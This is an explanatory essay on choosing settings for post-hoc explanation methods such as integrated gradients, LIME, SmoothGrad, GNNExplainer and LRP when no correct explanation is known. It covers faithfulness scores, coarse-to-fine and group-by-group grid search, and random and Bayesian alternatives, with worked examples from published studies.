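# Tuning post-hoc explanation methods when no correct explanation is known, and comparing them fairly

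## What explanation methods leave to be set, and why there is no answer key

A post-hoc explainer is a method for explaining the outputs of a trained machine-learning model. Attributions are among the most common kinds of explanation, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, though there are others, such as rules. An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, word or time point, a number for its influence on one output. A retina specialist might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

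Most explainers have settings that the user must choose before running them, and different values can give different attributions for the same model and input. Elsewhere in machine learning, people choose settings by checking results against correct answers, but the correct explanation is usually unknown. This makes it hard to choose the settings, and harder still to compare two explainers fairly, because each one's results depend on the settings chosen for it.

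### One classifier and its right answer

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. After seeing ten predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they also saw attributions from LIME, the explanation method introduced in the paper, 25 did.

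The ground-truth explanation of an output is the correct account of which features the model used. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the term by what influences the prediction, including spurious correlations. For the wolf classifier, the ground-truth explanation is therefore the snow, even though snow is an unreliable way to recognise a wolf.

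A person asked to mark the relevant region of a husky photograph will outline the dog. If the model relied on the snow, scoring against that outline will fail an attribution that correctly highlights the snow and pass one that highlights the dog. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) raises the same objection with a car on a road, where a box around the car penalises an explainer for finding that the model relied on the road. Sometimes people cannot say what to mark. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) uses images of diseased and damaged barley, where an expert's judgement may amount to "the whole grain looks unhealthy". For a grain that has lost part of its husk, it is unclear whether to mark the bare patch or its border.

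Scientific knowledge about the task has the same weakness. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, explained graph neural networks, models whose input is a set of nodes and the edges between them. On a dataset of 4,337 molecules, they counted it as a success that their explainer picked out carbon rings along with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups that chemists associate with mutations. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, used the same molecules but treated picking out the rings as a fault in the earlier explainer, because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. Both papers took their answer keys from chemistry and the data, not from the model.

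Researchers have an answer key when they build one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words counted, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Ying and colleagues attached small house-shaped patterns to artificial graphs and made the node labels depend on them. Planting a pattern in the data this way requires a further check, because a model may learn to predict the labels without using the pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol for text that includes this check. Researchers insert a known shortcut word, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then test whether the explainer ranks it near the top. Natural data rarely allow this. Removing a feature from a photograph, for example, requires replacing it with something else, and the replacement may itself affect the model's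 output.

Even complete knowledge of a model would not settle how much each feature influenced its output. Suppose a "model" returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3), and (0, 0) stands for missing features. The output is 1. Integrated gradients, an explainer described below, credits all of it to the first feature. Another method averages over the two orders in which the features could switch from 0 to their actual values, and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". The choice depends on what "influence" should mean, and several explainer settings are ways of deciding that.

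### What the user has to set

An explainer setting is a hyperparameter of the explanation method, not of the model it explains. Four families of explainers cover most kinds of setting.

Integrated gradients begins from a reference input, an "empty" input $x'$ that stands for missing features. (Much of the literature calls it a baseline.) The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradient of the model's output $F$ on the way. The attribution of feature $i$ is

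$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name to reduce the speckled look of plain gradient maps. The method adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps.

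LIME divides an image into segments, greys out random subsets of them and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, and the coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. The fit weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, so closer copies count for more.

Mask-learning explainers such as GNNExplainer require their own training. GNNExplainer gives every edge of a graph a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent so that the masked graph still yields the model's prediction. Penalties in the objective favour small masks with values close to 0 or 1. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, trains one network to produce such masks for many inputs.

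Some of the resulting settings only make a computation more exact, while others change the question that the attribution answers.

| Explainer | Setting | What it does | Published values | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Reference input | Defines what a missing feature looks like | Black image; all-zero word vectors | Question |
| | Steps | Sets how many points on the path enter the sum | 20–300 | Exactness |
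| SmoothGrad | Noise level | Sets how far the noisy copies stray from the input | 10–20% of the range of input values | Question |
| | Samples | Sets how many maps enter the average | 50 | Exactness |
| LIME | Kernel width | Sets how quickly a copy loses weight with distance | No agreed value | Question |
| | Samples | Sets how many altered copies the linear fit uses | 5,000; 15,000 | Exactness |
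| | Segments | Fixes the patches that receive one number each | Any standard segmentation algorithm | Question |
| Mask-learning | Size penalty | Charges the mask for each edge it keeps | 0.005 (GNNExplainer); 0.05 (PGExplainer) | Question |
| | Entropy penalty | Pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 | 1.0 (PGExplainer) | Question |
| | Learning rate | Sets the size of each adjustment | 0.001 (GNNExplainer); 0.003 (PGExplainer) | Exactness, with a weaker check |
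| | Iterations | Sets how long the adjusting goes on | 100–300 (GNNExplainer); 30 (PGExplainer) | Exactness, with a weaker check |

GNNExplainer also has a setting that limits the size of the explanation. On artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the planted pattern, which requires already knowing the correct explanation. On real graphs, they set it to 10.

### Exactness settings and question settings

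A function of one feature, which Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose, illustrates the distinction. Let $F(x)$ equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 from there on, and let the input be $x = 2$. With a reference input of 0, the exact integrated-gradients attribution is $F(2) - F(0) = 1$. The approximation is 0.67 with three steps, 0.80 with five and 0.99 with 101. With a reference input of 1, the exact attribution is $F(2) - F(1) = 0$, and no number of steps will change it to 1. Both exact values are correct, because the first measures what the feature contributed by rising from 0 to 2 and the second measures what it contributed by rising from 1 to 2.

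A setting is an exactness setting if increasing it brings the attribution closer to a fixed limit but takes more computation, and a question setting if changing it changes the limit.

One can check an exactness setting without an answer key. Attributions from integrated gradients must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the two and add steps if they disagree. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, though a strongly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Attributions that pass this check can still be inexact, because errors in different features can cancel. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares the attributions themselves. For an image classifier, it measured how far the attributions at step counts from 1 to 256 were from those at 300 steps, and chose 128.

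No check of this kind exists for the reference input. In the wolf classifier, the choice of reference determines whether snow can appear in the explanation. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that matches the reference input receives an attribution of zero. If the reference is a white image, pure white snow gets zero even though the classifier depends on it, and the calculation would still pass the sum test.

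SmoothGrad has one setting of each kind, the number of samples and the noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) explains that the averaged map approaches a limit as the number of samples increases, and that the noise level determines this limit. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, although *SAM* (2020) found that maps for ordinary classifiers still differed noticeably between 50 samples and larger numbers. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a noise level of 10–20% balanced sharpness against the structure of the image. They said they compared maps visually because there was no ground truth.

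In LIME, the kernel width sets the neighbourhood in which the linear model has to imitate the original one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME as one of several methods that fit a simple function to the model over a chosen neighbourhood. An altered copy of the input at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.02 if the width is 0.5 and about 0.78 if the width is 2. A model that curves sharply can have quite different slopes at those two scales. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still debate how to specify the width, and describes a reasonable choice as difficult or impossible when the shape of the decision surface is unclear.

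The two kinds of setting can interact. In an experiment on a toy dataset, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening the kernel worsened the linear fit but made repeated runs agree more closely. A sample count that suffices for a wide kernel may therefore be too small for a narrow one, so anyone who changes the width should recheck the sample count. Choosing a wide kernel for its steadier results also means explaining the model over a larger neighbourhood.

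Mask-learning explainers fit the scheme less neatly. The penalties are question settings because they set how small and how clear-cut an explanation should be. The learning rate and the number of iterations should affect only how well the optimiser minimises the resulting objective. But Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not convex, so gradient descent can reach different masks depending on how it is run. With the penalties fixed, one can still compare the final value of the objective between runs and prefer the lower. However, two runs can reach nearly the same value with different edges, in which case the objective can't be used to choose between them.

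### Scores in place of labels

To tune a model, a researcher usually trains it under several settings and keeps those that give the fewest errors on a labelled validation set not used in training. Tětková and colleagues could search for good training settings for their barley classifiers because experts had labelled each grain as damaged or sound, and the classifiers reached test accuracies of about 96%. They had no such labels for the explainers they then applied to those classifiers. They conclude that explanations cannot be tuned automatically because no single metric measures their overall quality. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, calls the situation a paradox, since judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

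Without labels for correct explanations, people usually tune against a faithfulness score, which measures how the model's output changes as features are removed or kept in the order the explanation ranks them. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output for the predicted class as pixels are removed, highest-ranked first. A smaller area is better, because the output should fall quickly if those pixels influenced it. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as pixels are added to an empty or blurred image, again highest-ranked first, and a larger area is better.

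Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the approach for images because they saw no objective measure of a heatmap's quality. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Write $x_0$ for the intact input and $x_k$ for the input after $k$ removals, out of $L$ in all. For one input,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x_0) - f(x_k)\bigr].$$

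Suppose that under one explanation the model's output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three removals. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.425. Under another explanation the output falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The drops are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 0.275. Both sequences end at 0.2, but the first explanation scores higher because its early removals lowered the output more. Researchers disagree about whether the output falls because the model has lost evidence or only because an image with holes in it is unusual.

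The score that judges explanations has its own hyperparameters, called metric settings. The clearest example is the value that fills the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred image, since a lone oval patch on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict a balloon. Another metric setting is the point at which removal stops. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) masked at most 15% of the pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that most studies go through the whole image and some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

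Gevaert and colleagues' notation separates explainer settings from metric settings. An attribution method is a function $E$ that takes a model, an input and an output class and returns an attribution. In the simplest case, a metric is a second function $M$ that takes that attribution, with the same model, input and class, and returns a single number. Explainer settings belong to $E$ and metric settings to $M$. They are easy to confuse because the same value can appear in both. For example, black may be the reference input of integrated gradients and also the colour that fills deleted pixels. Changing it in $E$ produces a new explanation, while changing it in $M$ only changes the existing explanation's score. When Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the plain canvas with a blurred one, the insertion scores of all the methods went up, although the explanations had not changed.

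## How a two-step grid search works

After choosing a score to use in place of a known correct explanation, a researcher can tune an explainer by searching for the settings that score best. The simplest method is grid search. The researcher lists a few values for each setting, runs the explainer with every combination and keeps the combination with the best score. Each run explains a whole set of inputs with one combination and averages the scores.

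The gain from tuning can be large. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (2022) planted small patterns in tree-shaped records and used GNNExplainer to rank the parts of each record. It then added parts in that order until the classifier's original decision returned, and counted those outside the planted pattern as unnecessary. With its earlier settings, GNNExplainer averaged 35.89 unnecessary parts, which was worse than the 22.04 from a random order. After tuning, it averaged 2.39. Tuning made much less difference when a clean-up step removed parts the decision did not need, with averages of 0.20 before tuning and 0.10 after.

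The price of a grid is the product of the numbers of values. With $m_k$ values for the $k$-th of $K$ settings,

$$\text{runs} = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_K .$$

*Unleash Graph Neural Networks from Heavy Tuning* (2024) gives a grid for training graph networks with two optimisers, six learning rates, four weight decays and three dropout rates, which makes 144 configurations. Adding one more setting with five values makes 720. *ExaTune* (2026), a project that evaluates every point of its grids, has 112,320 configurations in its largest. For explainers, Pahde and colleagues searched 2,592 configurations. Each run can also take a lot of compute. LIME with 5,000 samples calls the model 5,000 times per input, so explaining 100 photographs under one configuration takes 500,000 calls. Computing the deletion score requires more.

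People use "two-step grid search" for two procedures that reduce the computation required. One searches coarsely and then finely, and the other searches one group of settings and then another.

### A coarse grid, then a fine one

Suppose an explainer has two settings, each with a sensible range of 0.0001 to 1. A coarse grid of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each setting takes 5 × 5 = 25 runs. If the best score is at 0.01 for both, the fine grid uses five values of each setting around 0.01, each about 1.8 times the one before: 0.0032, 0.0056, 0.01, 0.018 and 0.032. This requires another 25 runs, one of which repeats the best run from the coarse grid.

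Covering all four decades at the fine spacing would take 17 values of each setting, or 289 runs. The two-step search takes only 50 runs, but it uses the fine spacing only within half a decade of the best point from the coarse search.

If the best coarse point lies on the edge of the grid, the score may still be improving beyond it, so researchers usually extend the grid. For example, if the best point has one setting at 1, they add the value 10 for that setting, which takes five more runs. They continue until the best point has worse neighbours on both sides.

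Lau and Gangat (2026) describe the whole procedure in *Competitive scaling of small-subsystem-optimization heuristics for LABS*, though for a very different problem from tuning explainers. They searched for sequences of +1 and −1 that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible, using an algorithm with two settings: $X$, the number of failed attempts before a random jump, and $Y$, the number of candidate updates it compares at each step. They scored each configuration by how fast solution time grew with sequence length, using the same ten starting points at every length from 27 to 50.

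The coarse grid had $X$ from 70 to 110 and $Y$ from 10 to 40, both in steps of 10. In the version of the algorithm that changes four variables at a time, the best point was at the top of the $Y$ range, so they extended the range to 60 and found the best value at 50. A fine grid with $X$ at 85, 90 and 95 and $Y$ at 45, 50 and 55 confirmed $X = 90$ and $Y = 50$. This search tested 38 distinct configurations, whereas a full grid over the same area in steps of 5 would have tested 99. In the version that changes eight variables, the best point in the fine grid was on an edge, at $Y = 45$, so they extended that grid as well and kept 45, which is also outside the original range for $Y$.

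The fine grid also needs to be extended when its best value is on the edge. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five kernel widths for LIME on IMDB film reviews. The faithfulness scores were 67 at width 15, 79 at 20, 74 at 25, 69 at 30 and 70 at 35. A coarse search that tried only 15 and 30 would choose 30, and a fine grid of 25, 30 and 35 would then choose 25, with a score of 74. Because 25 is on the edge of the fine grid, the search would extend to 20 and reach a score of 79.

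On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, the same paper's best score came at a kernel width of 35, the largest tested. A wider kernel might score higher, but probably not by much, since all five scores on this dataset lie between 77.9 and 80.6.

A range doesn't always need extending when the best value lies at its edge. The setting may have a natural limit, such as zero. An exactness setting will often score best at the top of any range. In the LIME experiments, faithfulness rose with the number of samples, which was fixed at 5,000, the most the budget allowed. For such a setting, it makes more sense to stop increasing the value when the attributions stop changing than to wait for the score to fall.

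The coarse stage can also remove a setting from the search. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which edits the weights of language models to change their behaviour, has one setting for each of three model components. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the fine grid had five values of each setting, or 125 combinations. For Gemma-2-2B-IT, the coarse search showed that editing one of the components had a negligible effect, so its setting was dropped, which left 25 combinations.

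### One group of settings, then another

In a group-by-group search, the researcher holds one group of settings at starting values and runs a grid over the other group. The researcher then fixes the group just searched at its best values and runs a second grid over the group held constant at first. The total number of runs is the sum of the two grid sizes. With the two settings above, one in each group, a search at the fine spacing takes 17 + 17 = 34 runs instead of 289.

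*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) has an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Some of its programs first imitated an expert and then improved by trial and error. The researchers took the network's design and the trial-and-error settings from the best trial-and-error run, then kept that design and took the imitation settings from the best imitation run. Each step can also tune a single setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement* (2021) carries the best value from each sweep into the next, and calls tuning one setting at a time coordinate descent.

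The saving depends on an assumption, that the best values in one group do not depend on the values in the other. Consider two settings, $a$ and $b$, with two values each and these scores:

| | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| $a = 2$ | 0.45 | 0.70 |

A search that starts from $b = 1$ compares scores of 0.50 and 0.45 and fixes $a = 1$. It then compares 0.50 with 0.48 and keeps $b = 1$. It stops at 0.50 and never tries the combination that scores 0.70. Repeating the two steps does not help, because changing either setting alone lowers the score. A search that starts from $b = 2$ finds 0.70 in its first step. The result therefore depends on a starting value that the researcher may have picked without much thought. Here the full grid would have taken only one more run.

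Explainer settings can interact, as LIME's kernel width and sample count do. If someone tunes the width first with too few samples, narrow kernels may score badly only because their fits are noisy. The search then fixes a wide kernel and does not retest the narrow ones when the sample count is raised later. It is safer to set the exactness settings first, at values high enough for the most demanding configuration in the grid, and then search the question settings together.

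Researchers in other areas have found ways to limit this problem. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), when the researchers changed the grid for one setting, they re-evaluated the values of all the others in that model, because the change could affect them. *Diffusing to the Top* (2024) tunes graph networks by first running a coarse search over all the settings at once, covering 10% of the full grid. It then fixes the optimiser and the size of the network at the winning values and tunes the learning rate and similar settings in a narrower range. This combines the two procedures, and the values it fixes were at least chosen in a joint search. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also combines them, but its second grid varies the original settings over a narrower range and adds new ones.

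### Where the coarse stage misleads

A coarse grid can miss a narrow optimum. Suppose that, for one setting, the score is 0.40 almost everywhere, rises gently to 0.60 around 0.1 and has a sharp peak of 0.80 at about 0.0003. The coarse values 0.0001 and 0.001 lie on either side of the sharp peak and both score 0.40, so the fine search is run around 0.1. The best value there has worse neighbours on both sides, so nothing shows that a higher peak was missed. The 17-value grid would have found that peak. On the IMDB reviews, LIME's score rose by 12 points between widths 15 and 20 and fell by 5 points between 20 and 25, so fairly sharp peaks do occur.

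*Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (Adžemović, 2026) reports a search that failed in a related way. The search tuned programs that follow people through video, scored from 0 to 100 by a measure called HOTA. It handled one setting at a time, trying evenly spaced values, narrowing the interval around the best one and repeating. It reached 53.69 with five values and three rounds of narrowing, but with four values and two rounds it never left its starting configuration, which scored 52.18. Adžemović blames the coarse spacing, although the failed run also compared candidates on three video scenes instead of six.

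Noise can also send the fine search to the wrong place. Faithfulness scores vary with the inputs in the sample, and LIME and SmoothGrad add further randomness. Suppose two coarse points have true scores of 0.60 and 0.57, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The worse point will score higher about 24% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each point reduces this to about 8%. With 25 coarse points, there are more chances for noise to give a worse point the top score, and the fine grid usually won't include the points that scored lower.

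It takes less computation to test every candidate on the same inputs, so that an unusually easy or hard input affects them all. Adžemović compared candidates on the same scenes and accepted a change only if it also improved the score on the full dataset. With the five-value grid, using three scenes led to a final score of 52.95, compared with 53.69 for six and 53.33 for nine. Each figure comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence that six scenes work better than nine.

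### Random and Bayesian search at the same cost

Random search draws each configuration at random from the search range. A 5 × 5 grid tries only five different values of each setting, while 25 random draws try 25. The extra values help when one setting matters much more than the other, because 20 of the grid's 25 runs repeat a value of the important setting.

For a fair comparison with the coarse-then-fine example, random search should get the same 50 runs. Fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one configuration from the best 5% of the range, but only about an 18% chance of landing in a particular square a quarter of a decade wide. The fine grid is certain to get that close to the optimum if the coarse stage chose the right area. Random search is therefore good at finding a decent configuration but poor at refining it. It does avoid the risk of a coarse stage choosing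 the wrong area. It is also more practical with many settings, because a grid with just two values for each of seven settings needs 128 runs.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used random search to vary three penalties in the objective of an explainer, a network trained to produce masks over images.

Bayesian search uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. One common version, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), models the good configurations separately from the rest and favours values that are more likely among the good ones. Later choices depend on earlier scores, so the runs can't all go in parallel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used TPE with 200 trials per search. Its explainer, PatternLocal, had four settings, including a choice between two kernel shapes.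 A grid of 200 runs covering both shapes could have tried only four or five values of each of the other three settings.

*OptiLIME* uses Bayesian search to choose LIME's kernel width because the quality of the linear fit varies noisily with the width. The user sets a target for $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. *OptiLIME* scores each width by its $R^2$ up to the target, and by twice the target minus $R^2$ above it. With a target of 0.90, an $R^2$ of 0.80 scores 0.80 and an $R^2$ of 0.96 scores 0.84. The score is highest when $R^2$ equals the target, which gives the widest kernel the user will accept.

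For a direct comparison, we have to return to object tracking. Adžemović ran the methods on one tracker with seven settings and measured each search by the number of video scenes it processed. After 2,500 scenes each, random search scored 52.28, a Bayesian method based on Gaussian processes 52.50, and TPE 53.27. The coarse-to-fine search scored 53.69 after 1,297 scenes. Without its quick comparisons on six scenes, it scored 53.08 after the same number of scenes, so part of its advantage came from using fewer scenes to score settings. Across eight pairs of tracker and dataset, TPE scored higher in four, the coarse-to-fine search scored higher in three, and they tied in one. The coarse-to-fine search reached a preset target sooner in seven of the eight. These results come from single runs, and none of the methods was a plain grid search. They support choosing either TPE or the coarse-to-fine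 search over random search for this task, but give little reason to prefer one of these two.

### What explainer papers report

Published coarse-then-fine grid searches of explainer settings are hard to find. The examples above come from combinatorial optimisation, language-model editing, reinforcement learning and object tracking. For explainers, the closest example to a group-by-group search is in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), where Hase, Xie and Bansal tuned one setting at a time.

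A single grid is more typical. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) introduced an explainer that looks for edges whose removal changes a graph network's prediction. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) introduced StEP, which suggests changes that would lead a model to a different decision. The table gives the values tried for both methods, as well as for the LIME variants and PatternLocal.

| Explainer and source | Search | Values tried | Selection score |
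|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* | Grid | Kernel width 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | Faithfulness, reported with two other scores |
| *CF-GNNExplainer* | Grid | Iterations 100, 300, 500; trade-off 0.1, 0.5; learning rate 0.005, 0.01, 0.1, 1; momentum 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9; three optimisers | Number of counterfactuals found |
| StEP, in *Simple Steps to Success* | Grid | Step size 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | Roughly, high success rate and short distance |
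| PatternLocal, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* | Bayesian, 200 trials | Bandwidth 0.5–30; regularisation 0.00001–100; two kernel shapes | Distance from the ground-truth mask |
| LIME, in *OptiLIME* | Bayesian | Kernel width | Closeness of the linear fit to a target |

Several of the best values were at the end of the range searched. CF-GNNExplainer did best with 500 iterations and a trade-off of 0.5, the largest values tried. On one of its three datasets, the largest momentum was also best. StEP's chosen step size, 1.00, was the largest tried too. Edge extension would have tested larger values, but these searches did not use it, so it is unknown whether larger values would have scored better.

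The choice of score matters at least as much as the shape of the grid. For LIME on the IMDB reviews, each of the three scores was best at a different width: faithfulness at 20, purity at 15, and brevity, by a small margin, at 25.

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, ran into a similar problem with a network that produces its own explanations and so needs no post-hoc explainer. They searched 30 combinations of five learning rates and six values of a penalty on large explanations, then repeated the selection using only the two smallest penalties. On a dataset of helpdesk records, the share of explanations that passed a sufficiency check, meaning that the features they name are enough to preserve the prediction, rose from 41% to 74%. The explanations also grew from 16 features to 23 on average, and the network's accuracy fell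 from 0.80 to 0.73. The full search had included the configuration with the higher share of sufficient explanations, but its selection score ranked another configuration higher.

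## The case for tuning against a measurable score

An explainer that does badly in a comparison may be a poor method or a good method with poor settings, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) compared two explainers on the image classifier EfficientNet-B0. On a faithfulness score where higher is better, excitation backprop reached 0.27. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reached 0.20 with one established set of rules and 0.30 with another. Testing only the first set would have made LRP look less faithful than excitation backprop.

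Poor settings can also produce false findings about how a method works. Data attribution methods score each training example, rather than each input feature, by its influence on an output. One of them, TRAK, saves computation by compressing the model's gradients to fewer dimensions. Keeping more dimensions should preserve more information, yet TRAK's results got worse, and the reason was an open question. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to a different setting, a regularisation value that stabilises the calculation. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did badly when this value was low. After tuning, more dimensions gave better results.

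Without a score, researchers usually adjust the settings until the attributions look reasonable. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that reasonable-looking attributions need not match the model's reasoning. With the wolf classifier, someone choosing by eye would probably keep the settings that highlight the animal and reject the ones that highlight the snow, even if the classifier relied on the snow. A score can be wrong too, but other researchers can recompute it and argue about whether it was the right one, which they can't do with an unrecorded impression.

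The score can come from the model's behaviour, as faithfulness scores do, or from an answer planted in artificial data.

### Tuning layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the network's output for one class and divides it among the neurons one layer down. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The amount that each neuron receives is its relevance. Under the gamma rule, neuron $j$ in the lower layer receives

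$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^{+})}\,R_k ,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance of that upper neuron. The term $w_{jk}^{+}$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\gamma$ gives extra influence to positive contributions.

Suppose an upper neuron with relevance 1 receives a contribution of 3 from one lower neuron and −1 from another. With $\gamma = 0$, the two lower neurons get 1.5 and −0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution doubles to 6, and they get 1.2 and −0.2. With $\gamma = 10$, they get 1.03 and −0.03, and as $\gamma$ grows further, the second neuron's share approaches zero. The shares always add up to 1, so checking the total cannot help choose $\gamma$. In the terms used above, $\gamma$ is a question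 setting, because it determines how much the evidence against a class counts.

Every layer can have its own $\gamma$ in LRP. Pahde and colleagues tuned LRP for VGG-13, an image classifier with ten convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, using six values of $\gamma$ (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10). Choosing a value separately for each of the 13 layers would give about 13 billion configurations. They therefore used one $\gamma$ for each of four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the fully connected layers. This reduced the number of configurations to $6^4 = 1{,}296$.

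Pahde and colleagues ran every combination on two versions of the network, one with its batch normalisation layers intact and one with them merged into neighbouring layers, for 2,592 configurations in all. In a trained network, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies its input by a constant and adds another. If one layer computes $wx + b$ and the normalisation then computes $s(z - \mu) + c$, a single layer with weight $sw$ and constant $s(b - \mu) + c$ gives the same result. This merging, which they call canonization, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes LRP's attributions, because LRP depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes.

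Canonization can matter as much as the choice of rules. It raised the faithfulness of excitation backprop from 0.15 to 0.31 on another classifier, DenseNet-121, but lowered that of one version of LRP from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. The EfficientNet-B0 scores at the start of this section are from the merged network. On the original network, both versions of LRP beat excitation backprop.

Pahde and colleagues scored each configuration on five properties:

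| Property | What they measured | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | AOPC, with blurred regions in place of removed ones | High |
| Localisation | How much of the attribution falls on the marked object | High |
| Complexity | How far the attribution concentrates on few pixels | High |
| Robustness | How much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly | Low |
| Randomisation | How similar the attribution is to one for a random other class | Low |

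Robustness depended on $\gamma$ in the first three layers and hardly at all on $\gamma$ in the other layers, while randomisation depended mostly on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers. For faithfulness, the best $\gamma$ in the early layers was quite different before and after canonization. The best configurations for faithfulness, localisation and complexity differed, and they produced visibly different attributions for the same photograph. All three had a high $\gamma$ in the early layers, which made the attributions less noisy. Most of these results are averages over all values of the other three $\gamma$s, so they do not show how the four $\gamma$s interact.

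Tuning thus replaces the choice of $\gamma$ with a choice of score. This is an improvement because hardly anyone can have a reasoned opinion on whether $\gamma$ should be 0.25 or 0.5 in layers 4–7, but users can often say whether faithfulness matters more than stability for their task. The VGG-13 results support Tětková and colleagues' point that no single metric measures overall quality, so users cannot tune for quality in general, but they can still tune for a property they specify.

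Some properties are better targets than others. An attribution can score poorly on localisation because the model didn't use the marked object, as in the earlier example of the husky and the snow. The sparsest attribution may also be wrong. In DenseNet-121, attributions before canonization were often concentrated on a few small groups of pixels, so they scored well on complexity but poorly on faithfulness.

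### Combining scores for game-playing agents

A user who needs several properties at once has to combine their scores. Huber and colleagues did this for programs trained to play four Atari games. They compared five explainers, including LIME and RISE, that alter parts of the screen and record how the program's output changes.

They used a form of the insertion score, restoring a fully altered screen 84 pixels at a time and recording the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. They made four versions of the score by altering the pixels to either black or random noise and recording either the action's q-value or its advantage. The q-value is the network's estimate of the future reward if the program takes that action. It may be high because the action is good or because the situation is good whatever the program does. The advantage is the q-value minus the value of the situation.

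To combine the four results, they first averaged those for black and random fills. They then standardised the q-value and advantage averages, so that neither would dominate because of its scale, and added them. For each explainer, they kept the configuration with the highest sum among those that took at most three seconds per attribution.

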